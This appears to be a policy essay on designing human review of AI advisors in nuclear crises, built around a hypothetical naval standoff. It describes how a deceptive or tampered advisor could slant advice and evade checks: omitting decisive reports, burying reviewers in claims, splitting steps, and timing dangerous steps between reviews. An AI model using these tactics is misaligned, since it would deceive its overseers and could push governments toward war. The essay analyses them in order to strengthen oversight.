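Reviewers therefore need a way to detect a slant without relying on their impression of a memo. One method is to check what the advisor leaves out. Suppose State A's staff collect the original reports each day, mark each one as alarming or reassuring, and find equal numbers of both. If an honest advisor is equally likely to omit either kind, then at least nine of ten omitted reports will be reassuring only about 1 per cent of the time. If that happens, somebody should investigate. The result would not show whether the cause was bias or intent, and an advisor with information about the test could omit equal numbers of each kind while still leaving out the one report that mattered, such as the diplomat's question about neutral inspection.

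### Tracing it to its premises

Reviewers who suspect that advice is slanted have to find the assumption behind the slant. Stanislav Petrov did this during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. He could not inspect the satellites that had raised the alarm, but he could question whether it matched how a war would start. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, quotes his reasoning: "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Petrov also spoke of a feeling in his gut, so his explanation may make the decision sound more reasoned than it was.

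State A's reviewers could do the same with the advisor's case for the deadline, which depends on three premises: that State B's captains have been ordered to stall, that State B will give way if pressed, and that it has rejected every other form of inspection. A reviewer can ask what evidence supports each premise and what the cabinet would do if it were false. The diplomat's message shows that the third premise is false. The reviewer should write the list of premises, since the advisor might list only the ones it can defend.

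Access to the original reports helps reviewers more than an explanation of the advisor's reasoning. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, summarised by Kahn and colleagues, found that the designs that protect best against automation bias make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

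Reviewers also need time to read those reports. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation. They describe a hypothetical exercise in which AI correctly detects that a rival's mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees this as a possible sign of preparation. Warnings, images and interpretations can arrive faster than people can absorb them. Slovic and Lin argue that better accuracy alone would not ensure that leaders give the consequences enough weight. An immediate goal such as protecting troops can draw attention away from a much larger but more remote catastrophe.

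Ordinary human weakness may undermine review even when the advisor is not malicious. An advisor steering toward confrontation could exploit the same weakness by sending more than anyone can check. If a brief contains 40 claims and each takes six minutes to verify, one reviewer needs four hours. If two of the claims are misleading and the reviewer has time to check only ten, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one misleading claim is 44 per cent. Checking the three premises that the decision depends on would take 18 minutes. State A should therefore limit the length of the advisor's briefs and have reviewers start with the premises.

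Careful checking takes time that a cabinet may not want to give. In a Taiwan crisis wargame that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Some analysts consider such delays dangerous because a commander may need to act quickly. But when State A is initiating a step, such as setting a public deadline, it usually has less reason to hurry than the advisor suggests.

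### Stopping or delaying a step

A reviewer who finds the faulty premise still has to influence the decision. State A can have reviewers assess each step, or the whole path at fixed intervals, and each arrangement has a different weakness.

| | Review of each step | Review of the whole path every 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| What it is likely to catch | A false claim or missing report behind today's proposal | A policy that has drifted from what the cabinet intended on day one |
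| What it is likely to miss | A series of small changes | Steps that begin and end between reviews |
| How an advisor could evade it | Split a large step into small ones | Propose the dangerous steps just after a review |
| Reviews in State A's original six days | Eight | Three |

Reviewing each step is less thorough than it looks. If a reviewer had a 20 per cent chance of noticing the slant each time, and the chances were independent, eight reviews would catch it 83 per cent of the time. But a reviewer who accepted the advisor's picture of State B on day two will probably still accept it on day five. At worst, eight reviews are little more likely to catch the slant than one. The person who approved the patrols also has a reason to think they were sensible and that inspections should therefore follow.

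Reviews at fixed intervals work best if the reviewers did not approve the earlier steps. They can compare the plan with the entry from day one and weigh it against the risk of all the remaining steps. But under the original plan, State A would have authorised its officers to fire and announced an automatic response on day five, between the reviews at the end of days four and six. By the second of these reviews, it would also have begun visible strike preparations. State A therefore needs a short check before every step that adds pressure, as well as the longer reviews.

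The reviewer's authority matters as much as the timing. If reviewers can only comment, a busy leader can note the objection and carry on. Israel's devil's advocate unit could do no more than comment in September 2023.

A reviewer with the power to impose a delay can make the cabinet spend time on the objection. The power should be limited, perhaps to 12 hours and one use per step, because reviewers can be wrong and nobody elected them. The leader should be able to override the delay by giving reasons in writing. Suppose waiting carries a 1 per cent chance of war per day and the deadline carries a 5 per cent chance. A 12-hour delay then adds about half a percentage point, so it lowers the total risk if it leads the cabinet to drop the deadline more than one time in ten.

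The default when a reviewer does nothing also matters. Kahn and colleagues note that psychologists have found people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the result is the same. If a step goes ahead unless the reviewer objects, silence is the safe choice for the reviewer's career. The procedure can instead require the reviewer to sign a statement that the step's main premises have been checked against the original reports, so that the step waits if the reviewer stays silent. Reviewers may start signing the statement out of habit, so it should name the reports they read.

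Delay can also be dangerous. A reviewer could use it to obstruct a policy for political reasons, or to gain time for State B if a foreign service had recruited them. If State B's ships were about to attack, 12 hours would be far too long, so the power to delay should not apply to immediate self-defence. An advisor might then describe an optional step as self-defence, so the naval commander on the scene, not the advisor, should declare an emergency.

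### When the AI advises restraint

Reviewers could avoid being steered by ignoring all AI advice, but they would then also ignore good advice to hold back. In 2019, Sankaran made an early case for AI that gives such advice. He distinguished the stress of having too much information and too little time in a nuclear crisis from the stress of fearing responsibility for mass death. He argued that warning systems already addressed the first by sorting data quickly. He wanted an algorithm to address the second by looking for evidence that an alarm was false and showing it to frightened leaders.

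One of his examples concerns alert levels, which are among the steps State A's advisor proposed. In November 1983, NATO was practising for nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer, and parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, recommended against raising the American alert level in response. In a now-declassified report, the president's intelligence advisers later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". Perroots had acted on instinct, without knowing how worried Soviet leaders were. An AI advisor could have given him a better reason by pointing out that the exercise itself might explain the Soviet alert.

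Sankaran proposed training such a system on past false alarms. But every past warning of a nuclear attack has been false, so a system trained only on them could score perfectly by calling every alarm false. It would also need realistic examples of true warnings. Suggesting peaceful explanations for a rival's alert or naval movements is an easier task, because governments have seen many of these and usually learned later what they meant.

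Whether blanket distrust does more good than harm depends on how common steering is and how much honest advice helps. Suppose an advisor steers in 1 per cent of crises and causes a war in 40 per cent of those. In 10,000 crises, it would cause 40 wars. If its honest advice prevents a war in 1 per cent of the other 9,900, it prevents 99, and a government that ignored it would be worse off. If it prevents a war in only 0.1 per cent of them, it prevents about 10, and ignoring the advisor would be safer. Nobody knows the real figures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the aim as calibration, which means matching people's trust in a system to how well it performs. But people cannot use a system's record to calibrate their trust if the system behaves differently in a crisis.

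Reviewers can instead set the standard of proof according to how much harm a mistake would do. If the advisor suggests answering State B's diplomat before setting a deadline, State A can try that and still set the deadline the next day if it fails. Once State A has announced a deadline or an automatic response, it can't easily withdraw it. Reviewers should therefore be strictest about advice to make commitments that are hard to reverse, and can require much less proof for advice to ask a question or wait a few hours.

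If the rule were lenient toward all restraint, State B's intelligence service could exploit it by tampering with State A's advisor so that it recommended patience while the ships unloaded. Some restraint is also hard to reverse, such as withdrawing the patrols and letting the cargo land. The reviewers should ask whether State A could still change course if the advice to show restraint turned out to be wrong tomorrow, just as they should for the deadline.

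## Combining the safeguards in one procedure

In a crisis, State A's four safeguards would require the same experts at the same time, so the cabinet needs a fixed order for them. Separate advice comes first because it produces the options. The red team then predicts how State B would respond to the leading option, and the specialists on State B use that prediction to check which ways out of the crisis would remain open. The risk reviewers need both results to estimate the danger of the steps still planned, and the cabinet decides after they finish.

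The custodian, who runs the debate among advisers, also keeps the time. The time budget below is illustrative, because nobody has tested a procedure like this in a crisis.

| Stage | Full run | Short run | What the short run drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate advice from two AI advisors | 3 hours | 50 minutes | The advisors' rebuttals of each other |
| Red team | 4 hours | 60 minutes | Players for State A's side |
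| Exit analysis | 2 hours | 40 minutes | Waiting for State B's reply |
| Risk review | 2 hours | 30 minutes | Separate estimates for each later step |
| Decision | 1 hour | 30 minutes | A second-chance meeting |
| Total | 12 hours | 3.5 hours | |

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) similarly separates quick techniques for decisions under time pressure from formal ones that can take several hours and work best with a separate team. It warns that such teams can be slow to form, so State A has to appoint and train its team in peacetime.

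### A crisis of six days

State A's original plan had eight steps in six days. The custodian would schedule five full runs, one each before the public warning, the inspections, the deadline, the pair of steps proposed for day five, and the strike preparations. The patrols and the higher alert on day two would each get a two-hour check, since the first run would already have examined the whole path. The reviews would take 64 of the 144 hours, which a staff could manage in shifts. If every step were approved, State A could still take all eight on the planned days.

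The combined procedure mainly changes when the cabinet learns things. On day one the ministers see the risk of the whole path and write down which steps they would refuse. On day three the advisors disagree about whether State B would accept any inspection, and the diplomat's question about a neutral country reaches the red team and the exit specialists that afternoon. The foreign minister can then ask State B about it before the navy stops a ship. Without the combined procedure, State A put off asking until day four, when inspections had already begun.

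### A crisis of six hours

Suppose State A learns at noon that an escorted convoy will reach its patrols at 6 p.m. The AI advisor proposes giving officers advance authority to fire and announcing an automatic response before the ships meet.

The custodian spends the first half hour checking whether the six-hour deadline is real. If the convoy travels at 15 knots, moving the patrols back 90 nautical miles would give State A six more hours, provided there is that much sea between the patrols and the island. The leader can order this without a review because it reduces the pressure on State B. If the patrols have to stay, the short run takes three and a half hours. That leaves an hour for orders to reach the ships and an hour spare for new evidence.

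The short run keeps the two evidence feeds, the specialists' own list of exits and the reviewer's signed check of the main premises. But the cabinet will see only that its advisors disagree, not how well each can answer the other. A red team that plays only State B may miss how State A's own officers would react, and in the longer exercise it was a player on State A's side who asked for authority to fire. The specialists will also have to guess whether State B would take an exit, because they can send a question but can't count on an answer.

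If the run is unfinished, State A should hold its position rather than rely on a reviewer's 12-hour delay, which makes no sense here. The same exception for immediate self-defence applies. If State A has less than about five hours, there isn't time for even the short run, because the staff also need to check the deadline and send out orders. Shanahan points out that leaders may have weeks in one nuclear crisis and minutes in another. State A should therefore decide in peacetime which steps it will never take without a review, and an automatic response is an obvious candidate.

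As a rough illustration of how haste weakens the procedure, suppose each of the four safeguards misses a steered step 50 per cent of the time in its full form and 70 per cent of the time in its short form. If the safeguards fail independently, all four miss the step about 6 per cent of the time in a full run and 24 per cent in a short one.

### How four checks become one

Those figures depend heavily on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten layers of protection that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion cases. If the layers always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is still 10 per cent, so nine of them add no protection.

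State A would be close to the second case if everyone worked from one advisor's summary. Suppose the summary hides the decisive report in 30 per cent of crises, and all four safeguards then fail. In the other crises they fail independently, and overall each one still misses half of all steered steps. All four would then miss a steered step 30 per cent of the time instead of 6 per cent. A fifth check of the same quality would hardly lower that figure, but a second evidence feed would lower it to about 11 per cent if it meant the report was hidden in only 10 per cent of crises.

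American intelligence made a mistake of this kind before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its October 2002 estimate that Iraq had biological weapons relied almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. Doubts about him never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims at the United Nations. After a year-long review, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed groupthink and a "layering" effect, in which analysts built new judgments on old ones without carrying the uncertainties forward (*Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, 2004, excerpted by OnTheIssues).

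The CIA's deputy director told reporters that after that failure the agency began to put every national estimate through a devil's advocate analysis (Los Angeles Times, *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*). But a devil's advocate with the same file would still have had only Curveball's claims to argue about. State A's procedure is also open to layering, because each stage uses the result of the one before. Every team should therefore receive the original reports as well as the previous team's conclusions, and pass on its doubts in writing.

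Similar models tend to miss the same faults, so State A would add another shared weakness if it used them to draft the plan, look for flaws in it and estimate its risk. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in software security when one kind of model writes the code, defends it and tests it. Using models from different vendors would not fully solve the problem because, as Chatham House notes, there is little data from nuclear crises for any model to learn from.

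Asking many models for a number doesn't remove an error they share either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared rough numerical estimates from 15 models. The models tended to overestimate or underestimate the same quantities, with error correlations of about 0.65 on the measures least affected by extreme cases. Errors were not clearly more alike within a model family than across families. Asking one model repeatedly averages out its random variation but leaves its typical error in place. State A should therefore not treat figures from several models as independent evidence in its risk record.

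| Shared input | Safeguards that rely on it | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Original intelligence reports | All four | A second staff with its own access to the agencies that collect them |
| State B's messages | All four | The full text, in a human translation |
| Judgement of State B's leaders | All four | A second specialist who has disagreed with the first |
| The time available | All four | The navy's own calculation of ships' positions and speeds |
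| The custodian's questions and log | All four | A deputy who can add questions and holds a copy |

The reports come first if State A can maintain only one second source, because people can use them to check most of the other inputs. Such checks will get harder as governments merge their data. Agahi describes Pentagon plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. Such a system could find connections that analysts miss, but every safeguard might then depend on it.

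Several safeguards can also depend on the same person. In State A's arrangements so far, the former ambassador plays State B's president, judges the exits and supplies an estimate for the risk record. If the ambassador misreads State B, all three safeguards can fail together, even if the AI works correctly.

### Delay, leaks and divided advice

If each full run actually delayed State A by 12 hours, and waiting carried a 1 per cent chance of war per day, five runs would add about 2.5 percentage points of risk. In the earlier Case 1, where the eight steps carried a 21.6 per cent chance of war, the procedure would lower the overall risk if it reduced the danger of the steps to below 19.6 per cent. That is a modest reduction, although the calculation leaves out what State B might do with the extra time.

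Leaks are harder to control. Kennedy told eight advisers about the deal to remove American missiles from Turkey. This procedure would involve about 25 people. If each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 8 per cent with eight people and 22 per cent with 25. Most of the 25 don't need to know everything, though. The red team, for example, can work without the secret annex on exits.

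The procedure will also produce more disagreement than a cabinet is used to. If the red team predicts escorts, the planners predict surrender and the two AI advisors differ, ministers may pick the view they prefer. The custodian should ask what fact would settle the dispute and whether anyone can find it out before the step is due. If nobody can, the cabinet should choose the version of the step that is easiest to reverse.

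Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what must be given up to make a system safe, and they list unwillingness to accept it among the conditions that can make many protections fail at once. A cabinet that finds the procedure too slow may drop all four safeguards together. The short run gives the cabinet a less drastic option.

### When only State A holds back

State B may have no such procedure and may take State A's caution for weakness. This happened in Payne's simulated crises. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and usually followed through, so its opponents learned that they could escalate against it safely.

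The procedure can reduce the risk of war even if only one government adopts it. In the earlier example, State A took eight steps and State B made eight replies, each with a 3 per cent chance of war, for a total risk of 39 per cent. If the procedure halves the risk of each of State A's steps, the total falls to 31 per cent. If both governments halve their risks, it falls to 21 per cent. State A can therefore get nearly half of the joint benefit by acting alone. But the gain disappears if State B becomes bolder and the risk of each of its replies rises from 3 to about 4.5 per cent.

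State B could also exploit the rules if it learned them. A near miss pauses State A's plan for six hours, so State B's captains could fire a warning shot whenever a pause was about to end. State A can limit the damage by keeping its existing patrols in place during a pause and by going straight to a short run if State B causes a second pause. It should keep the triggers and the risk ceiling secret, but it can disclose that the procedure exists, which might reassure State B that no sudden attack is coming.

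### An advisor that steers toward inaction

Most of these rules apply when State A adds pressure, so they would do little against an advisor that steered the state toward inaction. If State B's intelligence service had tampered with the advisor, it could omit the alarming reports, describe each new cargo as minor and recommend waiting for one more message. Each day's delay might look sensible, and nobody would propose a step that triggered a review.

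An advisor can cause similar harm without a hidden goal. Payne found that GPT-5.2's forecasts systematically underestimated its opponents' aggression. People can make the same mistake, as Israel did before the Hamas attack in October 2023.

State A therefore needs to run the full procedure every 48 hours, even if nobody has proposed anything. Waiting should go through the same stages as any other option. The red team plays a State B that expects no response, the exit specialists ask which of State A's own options will soon be unavailable, and the reviewers estimate the risk of waiting over the same period as the alternatives. On day one, the cabinet should write down the events that would make it act, such as the arrival of a particular weapon on the island. If the leader is advised to make a concession that would be hard to take back, he or she should read the original reports behind that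 advice before following it.

### What governments require in 2026

China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have made statements in favour of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, have not. Most of the statements concern the decision to use a nuclear weapon or control of the weapons, and a leader who announced a deadline because of a slanted AI summary would not break any of them.

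The American wording comes closest to covering advice. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. But an analyst could satisfy that promise by reading an AI summary and passing it on. The promise also applies only to starting or ending nuclear use, so it doesn't cover blockades, alerts or ultimatums.

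The word "informing" has not been widely adopted. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, called the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi simpler and less expansive. Shanahan noted that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI included the "informing" language, but that the final version did not mention nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who proposed a pledge of this kind at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that AI should be used throughout the nuclear command system and that the concern was the decision to launch. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that states had yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight.

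American law adds little to these safeguards. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes its three concerns: how weapons systems function, how forces validate messages from commanders, and "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. All three apply only after the president has received advice. The following year's act created a steering committee on future AI and a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Such assessments could help a government choose competing AI advisors, but they would not require it to consult two of them. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still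 urging Congress to add safeguards to the next act.

International rules are no stricter. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI, and the United States and China declined (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*). The Arms Control Association found no agreed guidelines on how states may use AI tools in nuclear operations.

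Existing official guidance is most useful on red teams. The British handbook covers both teams that attack a plan and "red cells" that take the rival's point of view. But it dates from 2021, before governments had today's AI advisors, and it teaches techniques without requiring a review before any particular step. Britain's defence secretary has also had a standing office for independent challenge, described in Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023).

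Proposals from outside government go further. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams called for every nuclear-armed state to include AI in its fail-safe reviews. These independent, periodic reviews check whether nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Williams argued that human control means little if leaders depend on AI assessments, and that AI already supports intelligence analysis and decisions outside nuclear command. In February of that year, 75 former ministers, military chiefs and other senior figures signed the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Group Statement* (2026), which supports stronger safeguards against accidental or mistaken nuclear use.

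The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) sets out minimum conditions for leaders, who must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

| Measure | Status | Which of the four safeguards it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges by seven nuclear-armed states | Political statements | None; a human makes the final nuclear decision |
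| Section 1638 | Statement of policy in US law | None |
| US framework for assessing AI models | US law | None directly; could help in choosing competing advisors |
| UK red teaming handbook | Official guidance | Red teams |
| Fail-safe reviews that cover AI | Proposal | Human review, but of systems rather than of a sequence of steps |
| European Leadership Network's conditions | Proposal | Human review, but of single assessments |

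None of these measures requires a government to analyse the rival's exits or add up the risk of the steps it plans. Fail-safe reviews are the easiest place to start, because they could test the whole procedure in peacetime. Reviewers could run ten invented crises, remove one important report from the advisor's brief in each, and record which safeguards detected the omission. If each safeguard misses half the omissions and they fail independently, all four should miss the same omission in three or more of the ten crises only about 2 per cent of the time. Three or more such failures would therefore be strong evidence that the safeguards share an input, and the exercise records should help reviewers find it.
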